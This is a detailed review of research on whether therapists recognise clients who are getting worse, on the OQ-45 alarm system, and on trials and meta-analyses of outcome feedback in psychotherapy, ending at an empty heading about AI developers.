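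Hatfield, McCullough and colleagues (2010), in *Do we Know When our Clients Get Worse?*, examined therapists' ordinary notes rather than forecasts made for researchers, as in Hannan's study. They used five years of records from a large university counselling centre, where clients filled in the OQ-45 before each session but therapists received no warnings based on it. Of 4,253 clients with at least two scores, 386 had begun in the distressed range and later scored at least 14 points worse. The researchers drew 214 of these at random and kept the 70 who had seen the same therapist at both sessions and had worsened within the first ten sessions.

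Only 15 of the 70 notes (21%) recorded that the client was worse. Another six gave the questionnaire score without comment, so those therapists may have known that the client was worse. Forty-one notes did not mention the client's progress.

Hatfield then looked at cases where the score had jumped by at least 30 points from one session to the next, a worsening that would be hard to miss. Of the 41 notes on these cases, 13 recorded the worsening and 25 did not mention the client's progress.

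Therapists may notice a deterioration without recording it. Hatfield and colleagues assume that they usually write it down, as good practice requires, but a therapist with another client waiting may write very little. The clearest errors are the eight of the 70 notes (11%) in which the therapist recorded that the client was unchanged or better. The true rate of missed deterioration could therefore be anywhere from 11% to 79%. Some of the 14-point rises may also reflect bad days or measurement error, because a client with many scores is more likely to have an odd one. Those explanations are much less likely for a 30-point rise.

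Therapists who noticed a deterioration did not always change the treatment, either. Of the 21 notes that recorded the deterioration or the score, five recorded a plan to continue treatment as before, five mentioned a referral for medication, and four described a change in how the therapist carried out the treatment. Only one mentioned exploring the deterioration itself.

Therapists need to know which of their patients are getting worse, even when the therapist is not to blame. Lambert notes in the 2013 article that some patients are already declining when they arrive, and others lose a job or a partner during treatment.

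### Why therapists miss it

Deterioration is rare, so a therapist who never predicts it will usually be right. Hannan's therapists were right about 509 of the 550 clients, one fewer than if they had predicted no deterioration at all. But rarity can't fully explain why therapists miss deterioration, because Hannan's therapists also misjudged whether clients were worse at the time, and in Hatfield's cases the worsening had already happened.

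Therapists may also miss deterioration because they have to remember how a client seemed weeks earlier, with dozens of other people's sessions in between. If this were the main difficulty, they should do much better when the change occurs between consecutive sessions. In Hatfield's records, 32% of the notes recorded the worsening in such cases, up from 21%. Since those changes were also at least twice the size needed to count as deterioration, the shorter interval seems to have helped rather little.

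Clients may also hide bad news from their therapists. Lambert cites 1993 research in which Hill and colleagues had clients review video of their own sessions, and concluded that clients deliberately concealed negative reactions. This could explain how a client might report distress on a form in the waiting room and seem fine ten minutes later. Such concealment would matter a good deal because therapists rely on what clients tell them. When Hatfield and colleagues asked practising psychologists how they know that a client has got worse, 17 of the 36 who answered mentioned the client's own report and only four mentioned a rating scale. But Hill's finding is direct evidence only that clients hide reactions such as annoyance at something the therapist said, not that they hide a worsening depression.

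Constantino found that therapists who underrated themselves had patients with better outcomes, especially among the most severely ill. Overrating was associated with worse outcomes, although for patients in general this link disappeared once the researchers controlled for how many areas each therapist was effective in. Walfish and colleagues suggest that self-assessment bias could be an unconscious way for therapists to stay motivated with very difficult cases, but Constantino's results give no sign that it helps patients or that correcting it would harm them.

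These results do not prove that humility helps. A therapist with many real strengths has more opportunities to underrate them, and differences between therapists explained only about 2% of the variation in outcomes after adjustment. Parker and Waller found that the clinicians with the lowest emotional stability thought 23% of their patients recovered, while those with the highest thought 55% did. The clinicians who gave the lower estimates may have been more realistic or may have been worse therapists, and there were only seven in that group.

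The best explanation seems to be that therapists rarely find out how their patients fare. Hannan's professionals had on average ten years of practice after their doctorates but did not beat the trainees at recognising failing cases, which suggests that experience alone doesn't teach this skill. In Parker and Waller's survey, clinicians who had been qualified longer rated themselves more highly, and hours spent in supervision made no difference. Supervisors mostly hear about a case from the therapist, so they may make the same mistakes.

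General information does not seem enough to correct the problem. The therapists in Hannan's study knew the rate of deterioration and still could not apply it to individual clients. Collecting the scores is not enough either. Clients at Hatfield's counselling centre completed a questionnaire before almost every session, but the therapists had to score it themselves and often did so after the client had left.

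## How a questionnaire and an algorithm flag a patient who is getting worse

To interpret a client's score of 89 on a distress questionnaire, a therapist needs to know whether people outside therapy score that high, whether the rise from 82 a few weeks ago is a real change, and how other clients who began at 82 were doing by the same session. Psychologists have already worked out these answers for the OQ-45, the questionnaire in Hannan's and Hatfield's studies, so software can check each new score in about a second and warn the therapist before the session begins.

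### The questionnaire

Lambert started work on the OQ-45 in 1992, after a consulting job with a large American company that managed mental health care for insurers. The company wanted to measure outcomes across all its therapists and spend less on overseeing them. If it knew which patients were not responding to treatment, its case managers could leave the rest alone. The questionnaire therefore had to be short and predict treatment failure early enough for someone to act.

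Patients spend about five minutes filling in the questionnaire before each session. They rate how often each of its 45 items was true over the past week. Thirty-six items describe problems, such as "I feel blue", and score from 0 for "never" to 4 for "almost always". The other nine describe good things, such as "I am a happy person", and score in reverse. The total runs from 0 to 180. The items cover symptoms (mainly of depression and anxiety), relationships, daily roles such as work or study, and well-being.

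To find out what a normal score is, Lambert's team gave the questionnaire to 815 people from the general community who were neither in therapy nor taking psychiatric medication. They averaged 45, with a standard deviation of 18.57, while 1,185 patients at outpatient clinics and private practices averaged 81. The cut-off lies between 63 and 64, about one standard deviation above the community average. If scores follow a bell curve, about 16% of the community sample would score above the cut-off and about a quarter of the outpatients would score below it. Because of this overlap, the cut-off is a poor test of whether someone needs therapy, but it allows a fixed definition of recovery. A patient has recovered if their score has fallen by at least 14 points and is now below 64.

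### How large a change has to be

The 14 points are the OQ-45's threshold for *reliable change*, a change too large to be explained by measurement error. *Clinical Significance* (Jacobson and Truax, 1991) proposed the index used to calculate this threshold. The calculation uses the standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely people's scores on the questionnaire vary, and the reliability, which measures how much of that variation reflects real differences between people, on a scale from 0 to 1.

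The OQ-45 has a reliability of 0.93, so error accounts for the remaining 0.07 of the variation. The typical error in a single score is SD × √(1 − reliability), or 18.57 × √0.07 ≈ 4.9 points. A change involves two scores, each with its own error. Independent errors partly cancel out, so the typical error in the difference is √2 times as large rather than twice as large, or about 6.9 points. Finally, 95% of the differences that arise from error alone will be within 1.96 times that figure. Putting the steps together:

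Reliable change = 1.96 × SD × √2 × √(1 − reliability) = 1.96 × 18.57 × 1.414 × 0.265 ≈ 13.6 points

This is close to the published 14, but it only illustrates the method, because Lambert's team used data from both patients and the community.

The result depends heavily on which measure of reliability the formula uses. The 0.93 measures how well the 45 items agree with one another at a single sitting. When people took the questionnaire twice, three weeks apart, their scores correlated at only 0.84, which would raise the threshold to about 20.6 points. The correlation is lower because people have good and bad weeks, which are real changes in how they feel but may have nothing to do with treatment. With a reliability of 0.84, about 9% of people whose underlying condition was stable would seem to get worse by 14 points or more from one test to the next, which is as large as the deterioration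 rate that Hannan's therapists heard about. Patients in therapy tend to improve, which makes a chance rise of 14 points less likely, but some recorded deterioration is probably just a bad week. *Reliable change and the reliable change index* advises researchers to describe their method in full, because there are several ways to estimate reliable change.

Some evidence from outside the questionnaire supports the 14-point threshold. Lambert cites a 1998 study by Lunnen and Ogles in which patients and therapists gave the highest ratings of improvement to the patients whom the OQ-45 classed as improved.

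A fixed threshold, though, is slow to trigger an alarm. A patient who starts at 82 and still scores 82 after ten sessions will never trigger one, even though most patients would have improved by then.

### Comparing a patient with earlier patients

An *expected-response curve* solves this problem by showing the range of scores at each session for earlier patients who began at the same severity. Lambert's team built the curves for the OQ-45 from the records of 11,492 patients (*Presidential address*, 2007). They sorted the patients by first score into 50 bands, each with at least 220 people. A band could be one point wide near the average score, where there were many patients, but had to be wider at the extremes.

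For each band, the researchers fitted a curve to the scores. The curves fall steeply at first and then flatten, because patients tend to improve most in the early sessions. The researchers then drew limits above each curve. A score among the worst 15% expected at that session produces a yellow warning, and one among the worst 10% produces a red warning. Either colour means the patient is *not on track*. A score within the limits produces a green message, and the therapist can carry on as before.

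Nearly all the useful information comes from the patient's first score and the later ones. Lambert reports that adding the patient's diagnosis, age or sex, the type of treatment, or the therapist's experience hardly improved the predictions.

An English system works in much the same way with two shorter questionnaires, one for depression and one for anxiety. *Feedback-informed treatment versus usual psychological treatment for depression and anxiety* (Delgadillo, de Jong and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial of the system in eight National Health Service organisations. The system's curves show an 80% prediction interval, a range that should contain the scores of 80% of similar patients at a given session, with about 10% scoring above it and 10% below. When a patient's score on either questionnaire passes the upper limit, the software raises a red signal. The researchers built the curves with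 records from a service outside the trial, so the trial tested the system on patients whose data had not been used to fit it.

Clinicians could instead write the alarm rules from experience. Lambert, Whipple and colleagues (2002), in *Comparison of empirically‐derived and rationally‐derived methods for identifying patients at risk*, compared such rules with the curves. The curves were more accurate at identifying patients who went on to deteriorate, but the clinicians' rules raised alarms sooner and were more likely to pick out the most seriously disturbed patients.

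### One patient over five sessions

Suppose a patient called Anna starts therapy with an OQ-45 score of 82. The table covers five of her sessions. All the numbers are invented, but the limits are about as far above the average as Lambert's description implies.

| Session | Average of earlier patients who began at 82 | Yellow above | Red above | Anna's score | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82 | – | – | 82 | None |
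| 2 | 78 | 92 | 96 | 79 | Green |
| 3 | 76 | 90 | 94 | 84 | Green |
| 4 | 74 | 88 | 92 | 89 | Yellow |
| 5 | 73 | 87 | 91 | 93 | Red |

At session 2 Anna is improving almost as fast as the average patient. A week later her score rises to 84, which is well within the normal range. By session 4 her score is 15 points above the average for patients like her, and at session 5 it passes the red limit.

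Anna is then 11 points worse than when she started, which is short of the 14 points that define deterioration, so a fixed threshold would not have flagged her. The curve flags her because other patients had improved by nine points over the same sessions. Her therapist might easily have thought she was about the same.

### What happens after an alarm

A red signal shows that a patient is doing badly but not why. Lambert's team therefore added *clinical support tools*, which consist of a second questionnaire and a decision guide. Only patients who have set off an alarm fill in the second questionnaire. Its 40 items cover the patient's relationship with the therapist (the *alliance*), motivation for therapy, support from other people, and stressful events.

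It has no total score, because a total would not help the therapist decide what to do. Instead, each of the four areas and each item has its own cut-off. For example, if a patient gives a low rating to "My therapist seems glad to see me", the therapist can greet the patient more warmly. The decision guide helps the therapist work through the possible problems and lists things to try for each. According to Lambert, about a third of patients who go off track have problems within the therapy, a third have problems outside it, and a third have both.

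Lambert describes a student who kept asking her therapist, an older man, for his opinion of wedding dresses. He first thought she was avoiding her fears about marriage. Then the OQ-45 flagged her, and the second questionnaire showed that she lacked social support. The therapist realised that her parents disapproved of her fiancé, and that her mother used every request for wedding advice to cast doubt on the marriage. He suggested a joint session with the parents. One anecdote from the system's developer is weak evidence that the system works, but it shows how a score can lead a therapist to reconsider an explanation.

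In the English trial, which had no second questionnaire, therapists learned a routine in a six-and-a-half-hour training course. They were to look at the graph with the patient at the start of every session and, if there was a red signal, discuss what might be getting in the way. They were then to take the case to their supervisor ahead of others, make a plan, and use later scores to see whether it was working. The graph also gives supervisors information that does not come from the therapist. Delgadillo and colleagues had no objective record of how often therapists followed the routine.

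### How many alarms are false

Even a good alarm will often be wrong when deterioration is rare. In Hannan's study, 40 of the 550 clients deteriorated. An alarm that detected 90% of those 40 but also went off for 20% of the other 510 would flag 36 clients who deteriorated and 102 who did not. Only about one in four of the clients it flagged would have deteriorated.

The alarm is still informative. Clients overall have a 7% chance of deteriorating, but the chance is 26% among flagged clients and 1% among the 412 unflagged clients, four of whom deteriorate. A supervisor with limited time can concentrate on the flagged quarter of clients and miss very few who get worse.

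The assumed 20% false-alarm rate is realistic for the OQ-45. *Bridging the feedback implementation gap* (Ramsperger, Witthöft and Bräscher, 2024) cites rates of 18.0% and 19.1% from two earlier studies of its curves. The 90% detection rate is less certain. It comes from Lambert's 2015 account of Hannan's study, but his 2007 address gives 77% for the same study and adds that the algorithm produced numerous false alarms. At 77%, the example would have about 31 correct alarms instead of 36, and 23% of all alarms would be right. The address also puts the usual figure across studies at about 20%.

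Other systems have done worse. In the control group of the English trial, therapists never saw the red signals, so the signals could not affect the patients' outcomes and the group is a fair test of how well they predict. Ramsperger and colleagues compared several alarm rules using the records of 3,758 patients at a German clinic, who filled in a different questionnaire, once every five to 20 sessions. The table includes two of their rules. One is a fixed reliable-change threshold. The other predicts a patient's progress from the 30 most similar earlier patients and has a deliberately low limit, which about a quarter of patients should exceed at any one check.

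| | Deteriorating patients flagged | Other patients flagged | Alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 36 of 40 (90%) | 102 of 510 (20%) | 26% |
| Delgadillo and colleagues, control group | 68 of 76 (89%) | 542 of 981 (55%) | 11% |
| Ramsperger and colleagues, fixed threshold | 56 of 110 (51%) | 130 of 3,648 (4%) | 30% |
| Ramsperger and colleagues, similar patients | 96 of 110 (87%) | 1,220 of 3,648 (33%) | 7% |

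The English system flagged 58% of all patients in the control group, although only 10% should exceed its limit at each check, because patients were checked many times. A typical patient attended six sessions, which gave five scores after the first on each of two questionnaires. If those ten checks were independent and each had a 10% chance of an alarm, 65% of patients would set off at least one (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). One patient's scores are not independent, so the real figure should be lower.

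In the German results, the fixed threshold missed nearly half of the patients who deteriorated. The more sensitive rule found most of the patients who deteriorated but also raised more than 1,200 false alarms. Deterioration was also rarer there, at 3%. At that rate, only about 12% of alarms would be correct, assuming the same 90% detection rate and 20% false-alarm rate as in the worked example.

Each false alarm takes up some of the patient's and therapist's time, and Ramsperger and colleagues warn that therapists may start to ignore the signals if too many are wrong. For one of their rules, they assumed that missing a deteriorating patient is five times as bad as a false alarm. On that assumption, the 36 correct alarms in the worked example outweigh the 102 false ones (36 × 5 = 180), but the 68 correct alarms in the English control group do not outweigh the 542 false ones (68 × 5 = 340).

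That calculation underrates the English system because it counts an alarm as useful only if the patient deteriorated. Among flagged patients in the control group, 52% reliably improved, compared with 70% of unflagged patients. The alarm was wrong for those 52%, but more than a third of the flagged patients neither improved nor deteriorated, and a therapist would probably want to know about them too.

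The published figures may also overstate the alarms' accuracy, because most of these studies use the same questionnaire to trigger the alarm and to determine later whether the patient deteriorated. A patient who tends to exaggerate on that form will do so both times. Ramsperger and colleagues tested this in 2,506 patients with a depressive disorder by measuring the outcome with a separate depression questionnaire. The share of correct alarms from the fixed threshold fell from 30% to 14%. The more sensitive rule was less affected, detecting 79% of deteriorating patients instead of 87%.

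### What the therapist does not control

The patient answers the questionnaire, and the software compares the answers with a limit that researchers set before the patient arrived. The therapist's opinion plays no part in the alarm, so a therapist cannot prevent one by explaining away a bad score as a difficult week. This matters because therapists can notice that a patient is worse without predicting that treatment will end badly. According to Lambert's 2007 address, Hannan's therapists correctly recognised 16 clients as worse than when they started, but predicted a bad ending for only three of all their clients.

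Comparison with other patients also corrects for a therapist's own standards. A therapist whose clients mostly make little progress will come to see slow progress as normal. The curves come from thousands of patients of many therapists, so one therapist's experience doesn't shift them. But they describe the results of ordinary care, which isn't necessarily good, so if patients at a given severity usually improve little, a patient who improves little will count as on track.

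The system depends on patients being willing and able to report how they feel. Lambert acknowledges that the OQ-45 measures only the disturbance a person is experiencing "or willing to report". *The Brief Symptom Inventory and the Outcome Questionnaire-45* found that more than 30% of hospital inpatients did not respond, and that inpatients tended to skip the questions on work and intimate relationships. It recommends adding clinicians' ratings, which would bring back some of the judgement the questionnaire was meant to replace.

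Deterioration can also be hard to detect in very ill patients. The English depression questionnaire has a maximum score of 27, and a patient's score must rise by at least six points to count as reliable deterioration. The score of a patient who starts at 22 or above cannot rise that far, however much worse they become.

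## Does outcome feedback improve care, and for which patients?

Researchers test outcome feedback by comparing patients whose therapists see progress scores and warnings with patients whose therapists don't. The first trials, in the early 2000s, suggested that feedback could prevent most of the deterioration among patients flagged as not on track. Later trials and reviews found much smaller benefits. On average, feedback improves results slightly. Whether it helps flagged patients more than others depends on the feedback system and on what counts as help.

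### The early trials

The most impressive figures come from *Enhancing Treatment Outcome of Patients at Risk of Treatment Failure* (Shimokawa, Lambert and Smart, 2010), which reanalysed the records of 6,151 patients from six studies of the OQ-45 system. Five of the studies took place at a university counselling centre and one at a hospital outpatient clinic. The same therapists treated patients with and without feedback. Among patients who were not on track, 20.1% of those in usual care ended treatment worse than they began, compared with 5.5% of those whose therapists received both the alarm and the clinical support tools.

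These two percentages describe differently selected groups. The 5.5% covers only patients who stayed in treatment long enough, and filled in enough questionnaires, for the tools to have had a chance to work, which excludes nearly half of the patients assigned to the tools. The researchers applied no such filter to usual care. Flagged patients who leave early tend to do badly whatever their therapist sees. Across all the groups, 22.8% of those who left within five sessions deteriorated, compared with 11.7% of those who stayed longer.

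| Flagged patients who deteriorated | Everyone assigned | Only those who stayed long enough |
|---|---|---|
| Usual care | 64 of 318 (20.1%) | No filter applied |
| Alarm to therapist | 58 of 427 (13.6%) | 24 of 263 (9.1%) |
| Alarm to therapist and patient | 35 of 222 (15.8%) | 26 of 177 (14.7%) |
| Alarm and support tools | 47 of 415 (11.3%) | 12 of 217 (5.5%) |

The fair comparison is between 20.1% and 11.3%, or about nine fewer deteriorations per 100 flagged patients. That would still be a large benefit. But of the 198 patients excluded from the 5.5% figure, 35 (17.7%) deteriorated, a rate almost as high as in usual care.

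Even the 11.3% does not come from a straightforward randomised comparison. The counselling centre was so impressed by the first results that it made feedback part of its standard care, so the last two studies had no usual-care group. Shimokawa and colleagues compared patients in those two studies with usual-care patients from the earlier ones. In the only study that had both the tools and a usual-care group, therapists chose which flagged patients would get the tools. Compared with the alarm alone within the same studies, the tools raised the odds of improvement by about half, but the difference in deterioration could easily have been chance.

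Flagged patients in the support-tools group also attended 3.4 more sessions on average than those in usual care, so some of the benefit may simply come from having more therapy. Feedback may still deserve credit, since persuading discouraged patients to stay may be one of the ways it works, but the extra sessions add to the cost of treatment.

Lambert, who has a financial interest in the OQ-45, co-wrote all six studies. The review itself asks for replications by other research groups.

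### A large trial in England

Delgadillo and colleagues, who declared no financial interests, ran the largest such test. They randomly assigned 39 therapists to use feedback and 38 to work as usual, and followed all 2,233 of their eligible patients in eight NHS organisations. Randomising therapists rather than patients prevented anyone from applying what they learned from the system to control patients. Control therapists could still see a graph of each patient's scores, but without the expected-response curves or the red signals. The trial therefore tested what the alarms and their accompanying training added to measurement.

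Across all patients, feedback had no significant effect on symptoms at the end of treatment. Among the 1,288 patients who were not on track, those in the feedback group finished with less severe depression (by 0.23 standard deviations) and anxiety (by 0.19), and less difficulty with work and social life (by 0.22).

| | Feedback | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Deteriorated, all patients | 4.2% | 7.2% |
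| Deteriorated, not on track | 6.5% | 11.1% |
| Improved, not on track | 60.8% | 52.0% |
| Dropped out, not on track | 24.6% | 24.8% |

For patients who were not on track, the odds of deterioration were 1.73 times as high without feedback as with it (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 2.54). Therapists would have to use feedback with about 22 of these patients to prevent one deterioration.

The gap in improvement was bigger, at almost nine percentage points, but it was not statistically significant once the analysis allowed for starting severity and differences between therapists. Differences between therapists explained about 11% of the variation in outcomes, considerably more than feedback did, so a few unusually good therapists in one group could have produced much of the gap.

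The effects on symptoms are probably smaller than the published 0.23 and 0.19. Those numbers match the gaps between the groups' raw final scores, but flagged patients in the feedback group had started treatment about one point lower on the depression questionnaire. The coefficients of the trial's statistical model, which adjusts for starting scores, imply that feedback lowered flagged patients' final depression scores by about 0.8 points on a 27-point scale, or 0.12 standard deviations, and their anxiety scores by about 0.09 standard deviations. The result on deterioration is more reliable because it is based on each patient's change from their own starting score.

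The therapists were volunteers and knew which group they were in, which may have made those in the feedback group try harder. The researchers also measured outcomes only at the last session, so nobody knows whether the benefit lasted.

### What the pooled studies show

*Using progress feedback to improve outcomes and reduce drop-out, treatment duration* (de Jong, Conijn and colleagues, 2021) is the broadest review, covering 58 studies with 21,699 patients and including unpublished data obtained from other researchers. Patients whose therapists received feedback ended treatment 0.15 standard deviations better off than the rest. That is roughly 3.5 points on the OQ-45, where patients' starting scores have a standard deviation of about 23, and a quarter of the change that counts as reliable.

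Only 27 of the studies reported separate results for patients who were not on track. The average benefit for these patients was 0.17, hardly more than for patients in general. De Jong and colleagues had expected a much larger difference, because a therapist who hears that a patient is doing well has no reason to change anything.

In the 26 studies with data on deterioration, 4.6% of patients got worse with feedback and 5.4% without it. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). If it is real, feedback prevents one deterioration for every 125 patients. A single trial would need about 11,600 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference this small, so the result doesn't settle whether feedback prevents deterioration. Excluding the English trial also lowers the odds ratio from 1.16 to 1.10, where 1 means no difference.

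Feedback significantly reduced dropout, from 24.5% to 20.9%. But these figures include people who left only the study as well as those who left therapy, and patients in the feedback arm may be more willing to keep filling in forms because that arm is more interesting.

Other reviews reached different conclusions. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, published one by Kendrick and others in 2016. According to de Jong and colleagues, it found no overall effect but a benefit of 0.22 for patients who were not on track. Delgadillo and colleagues report that it rated the quality of the studies as generally low. *Collecting and Delivering Progress Feedback* (Lambert, Whipple and Kleinstäuber, 2018) reviewed 24 studies and found that feedback reduced deterioration and nearly doubled the rate of reliable improvement among patients with a poor predicted outcome.

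*The effect of using the Partners for Change Outcome Management System* (Østergård, Randa and Hougaard, 2018) reviewed 18 studies of that system, a rival to the OQ-45. Patients fill in its forms during the session and discuss them with the therapist. The benefit was 0.45 standard deviations in counselling services but only 0.10 in psychiatric services, not significantly different from zero. Almost all of the counselling studies came from researchers who favoured the system and measured success only with its own form.

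| Review | All patients | Patients not on track |
|---|---|---|
| Shimokawa and colleagues (everyone assigned) | 0.12 | 0.28 with the alarm, 0.44 with support tools |
| Kendrick and others, 2016 | No effect | 0.22 |
| Lambert, Whipple and Kleinstäuber (OQ-45 system) | 0.14 | 0.33, or 0.49 with support tools |
| Østergård and colleagues (rival system) | 0.27 | No effect |
| De Jong and colleagues | 0.15 | 0.17, or 0.36 with support tools |

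Someone who reads only a summary of this research may get a more favorable impression. *Parenting Interventions for Child Mental Health*, a 2026 review, gives a range of 0.29 to 0.36 for adults who are not on track, well above the 0.17 from the largest review.

### Why the estimates differ

The two estimates differ because they draw on different studies, not because of the statistical methods. When de Jong and colleagues applied their own method to the studies that Lambert, Whipple and Kleinstäuber had used, they got 0.36 for patients not on track, close to the original 0.33. Of the studies that used the OQ-45 system, 78% reported results for these patients, compared with 43% for the rival system and 27% for all others. Two researchers then supplied new analyses of six studies of the rival system, and these analyses brought the average down.

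Some of the variation probably comes from *allegiance*, the tendency of researchers to get better results for methods they favour. When researchers evaluate a system they built, this is a form of self-assessment bias. They may train therapists in it more thoroughly or choose the analysis that makes it look best. In de Jong's review, the benefit was 0.21 in studies with a developer among the authors and 0.12 in the others. That gap could be due to chance, but the review found a clearer effect of developers' involvement among patients who were not on track.

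A more serious problem is that most studies use the same questionnaire to guide the treatment and to judge it. A patient who talks with a therapist every week about why their scores aren't falling may start reporting lower numbers out of politeness, or because the conversations have changed how they read the questions. Studies that measured the outcome with a separate questionnaire found a benefit of 0.08, which was borderline statistically significant, while studies that reused the feedback questionnaire found 0.19.

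Comparisons between studies are weak evidence because studies differ in many ways. But de Jong and colleagues also compared questionnaires within the studies of the rival system. The benefit was 0.35 on the system's own form and 0.15 on the other questionnaires. The form may be more sensitive to real change, but it may also overstate the benefit, since patients often complete it in front of the therapist.

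The five studies at the counselling centre used parts of the same usual-care group as controls. If those patients happened to do badly, feedback would look good in all five, and counting the studies separately would treat one chance result as several pieces of evidence. De Jong and colleagues merged the five into a single result.

Newer studies also tend to find smaller effects, by about 0.02 standard deviations for each year since 2001. Many services now measure outcomes anyway, so control groups in newer studies may already get some of the benefit. But this can't explain much of the decline, because leaving out the studies in which control therapists could see some scores raised the average effect only from 0.15 to 0.17.

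Therapists' expectations are harder to rule out, because therapists know if they aren't receiving alarms. *Study protocol for a triple-blind randomised controlled trial* describes a way to address this in internet-delivered therapy. The researchers gave the control therapists a sham explanation of the study, so that they would believe they were the experimental group and that the trial was testing their manual and supervision.

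### When feedback fails

Feedback most often fails because therapists don't use it. De Jong and colleagues describe a 2012 Dutch trial, also led by de Jong, in which only half of the therapists actively used the feedback reports, and feedback helped only those therapists' patients. This doesn't prove that using the reports would have helped the other therapists' patients, since therapists who use them may be more conscientious in general.

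An American trial with young people (Bickman et al., 2016) took place at two sites. One site failed to put the feedback system into practice, and feedback had no effect there. An average across both sites mixes the effect of using feedback with the effect of having a system that goes unused. A manager deciding whether to buy the system might well want that average, but it understates what feedback can do for a therapist who uses it.

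Feedback may also harm some patients. Delgadillo and colleagues cite a 2017 trial, also led by de Jong, among people in inpatient or day treatment for personality disorders. Feedback possibly worsened outcomes for patients who were not on track and had a "cluster B" disorder, such as borderline personality disorder. This is a single subgroup finding that chance could explain. But Errázuriz and Zilcha-Mano raised a similar concern after a Chilean trial with 547 patients, writing in their paper's title that for severely ill patients, "discouraging news may be worse than no news".

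Shimokawa and colleagues found weak signs of the same pattern. When flagged patients received the progress report as well as their therapists, the share who improved rose from 30.9% to 38.7%, but the share who deteriorated also rose slightly, from 13.6% to 15.8%. Neither difference was statistically significant. The researchers suggest that such reports may help some patients and hurt others. A graph showing poor progress might prompt one patient to speak up and convince another that they are beyond help.

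Feedback may help the most severely ill patients least. In de Jong's review, the average benefit was 0.21 in services for mild problems, 0.15 for moderate ones and 0.06 for severe ones, although these differences could be due to chance. The results in psychiatric services were also weak.

### Research since 2025

Recent work has focused on getting therapists to use feedback at all. *Guideline adherence in depression outcome measurement*, a Swedish study from late 2025, found that psychiatric clinics recorded outcomes inconsistently despite official guidelines. Recording was much more consistent in internet-based treatment because the software sent out the questionnaires automatically.

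Williams, Aarons and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of a leadership-focused implementation strategy on uptake of digital measurement-based care*, tested whether training managers would lead clinicians to use feedback more. They gave 21 American clinics for young people free access to a version of the OQ-45 system and trained the clinicians to use it. In 11 randomly chosen clinics, managers also received 30 hours of leadership training and weekly coaching for a year. At month 13, clinicians in those clinics viewed feedback for about eight more young people per clinic per month than clinicians in the other ten. By month 35, the difference had shrunk to 1.4.

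These clinics treated several hundred young people a year, so eight a month is a modest gain and 1.4 is very little. The analysis counts the reports clinicians opened and doesn't measure whether patients improved. It does show how quickly the habit of opening them fades, even when the software is free and managers have been trained to promote it.

Outcome data could also be useful in clinical supervision. *The Use of Routine Outcome Monitoring in Clinical Supervision* (Teti, Lo Coco and colleagues, 2026) found only 17 studies on the subject. In one survey, 19.3% of clinicians discussed outcome data with their supervisors, and in another, 26.5% of training clinics used the data in supervision.

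The evidence on whether using outcome data in supervision helps patients is mixed. In a trial with 110 patients, outcomes were better when supervision included the data. In a Scottish trial with 125 patients, outcomes did not differ significantly, although therapy informed by the data was shorter. Therapists in the Scottish trial who did not share outcome data with their supervisors perceived more improvement in their clients than those who did. If the two groups of clients improved about equally, the therapists who did not share data were more optimistic.

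Large services can now collect outcome data. *Depression and Anxiety Outcomes in a Technology-Enabled Psychotherapy Practice* reports on 2,984 patients who completed more than 95% of their questionnaires. By the end of care, 79.2% had improved by a clinically meaningful amount. But the study had no control group, and the paper states that the results can't be attributed to the monitoring. People often seek therapy when they feel at their worst, so many would have improved anyway.

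Better trials are under way, but not all of them will be large enough to reliably detect a small benefit. *Improving Outpatient Psychotherapy for Adults With Major Depressive and Anxiety Disorders* (Schiepek and Wackernagel, 2026) describes a German trial in which patients rate themselves every day and discuss the charts with their therapists. Each therapist treats patients with and without feedback, which separates the effect of feedback from the therapist's skill. The researchers plan to recruit 100 patients, follow them for six months after treatment, and publish in 2027. With 50 patients in each group, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a benefit of about 0.56 standard deviations, nearly four times the average that de Jong and colleagues found.

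### Feedback to doctors

Medicine has a much larger literature on a related method, *audit and feedback*. Someone measures how often a health professional follows a recommended practice, such as not prescribing antibiotics for a cold, and shows them the result. Cochrane's *Audit and feedback* (2026) covers 292 randomised trials, most of them with doctors, but its main analysis includes only trials found by June 2020.

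In the 177 trials that compared feedback with no feedback, the median gain was 2.7 percentage points. A weighted average, which gives larger trials more influence, was 6.2 points. Gains of this size would raise the share of patients getting the recommended care from 60%, for example, to about 63% to 66%. At least a quarter of the comparisons showed no gain, and another quarter showed gains of 8.6 points or more.

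These trials mostly measured prescribing and test-ordering, which are things doctors do, and so they can't show how much healthier the patients became. Most also combined feedback with something else, usually teaching. Still, they are numerous enough to suggest what makes feedback work. According to Cochrane, it had larger effects when it:

- showed a person their own results rather than their team's
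- compared them with top performers or a benchmark (comparison with the average colleague made no clear difference)
- involved a respected colleague whom they already knew
- came with a specific plan for improvement.

Effects were smaller in trials that repeated the feedback, which the reviewers had not expected. All of these patterns come from comparing different trials, so they are weaker evidence than the overall average.

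Professionals whose performance was low to begin with also improved more, which fits the idea that feedback helps most where care is poor. Part of the reason is that a doctor who already follows the guideline for 95% of patients has little room to improve.

### Does feedback help most where patients are deteriorating?

In the English trial, only 13 of the 945 therapy patients who stayed on track deteriorated, five with feedback and eight without. Feedback could prevent few deteriorations in that group, so nearly all of any reduction had to come from the flagged patients. The trial gives good evidence that feedback did reduce deterioration among them, at least when volunteer therapists treated mostly mild and moderate problems. The pooled studies also suggest a reduction but don't establish one.

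The claim that feedback especially helps patients who are not on track is much weaker for symptoms in general. The average benefit is 0.17 for those patients and 0.15 for everybody, which is practically no difference, and individual trials disagree. A Norwegian trial of the OQ-45 system found a benefit for patients as a whole but none specific to those who were not on track. The rival system also seems to help patients in general, but not to give extra help to those who are struggling. It may work by getting patient and therapist to talk about progress at every session, whether or not the patient is getting worse.

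The type of feedback therapists receive may matter more than which patients are flagged. Among patients who were not on track, de Jong and colleagues found a benefit of 0.04 when therapists saw only raw scores, 0.12 when they saw a comparison with expected progress, and 0.36 when they also had clinical support tools. But the 0.36 rests on six studies, all of the OQ-45 system, and developers' involvement inflated results for these patients. For deterioration, the tools did no better than the comparison with expected progress.

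In outpatient care for mild and moderate problems, then, an alarm probably prevents some deterioration among the patients it flags, provided that therapists look at it and know how to respond. The benefit is probably closer to the English trial's one in 22 flagged patients than to the one in seven that the 5.5% figure implies. For people with severe illness or personality disorders, who may have the most to lose from a failed treatment, there is no good evidence of a benefit and some reason to fear harm.

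## Do AI developers misjudge their own systems?

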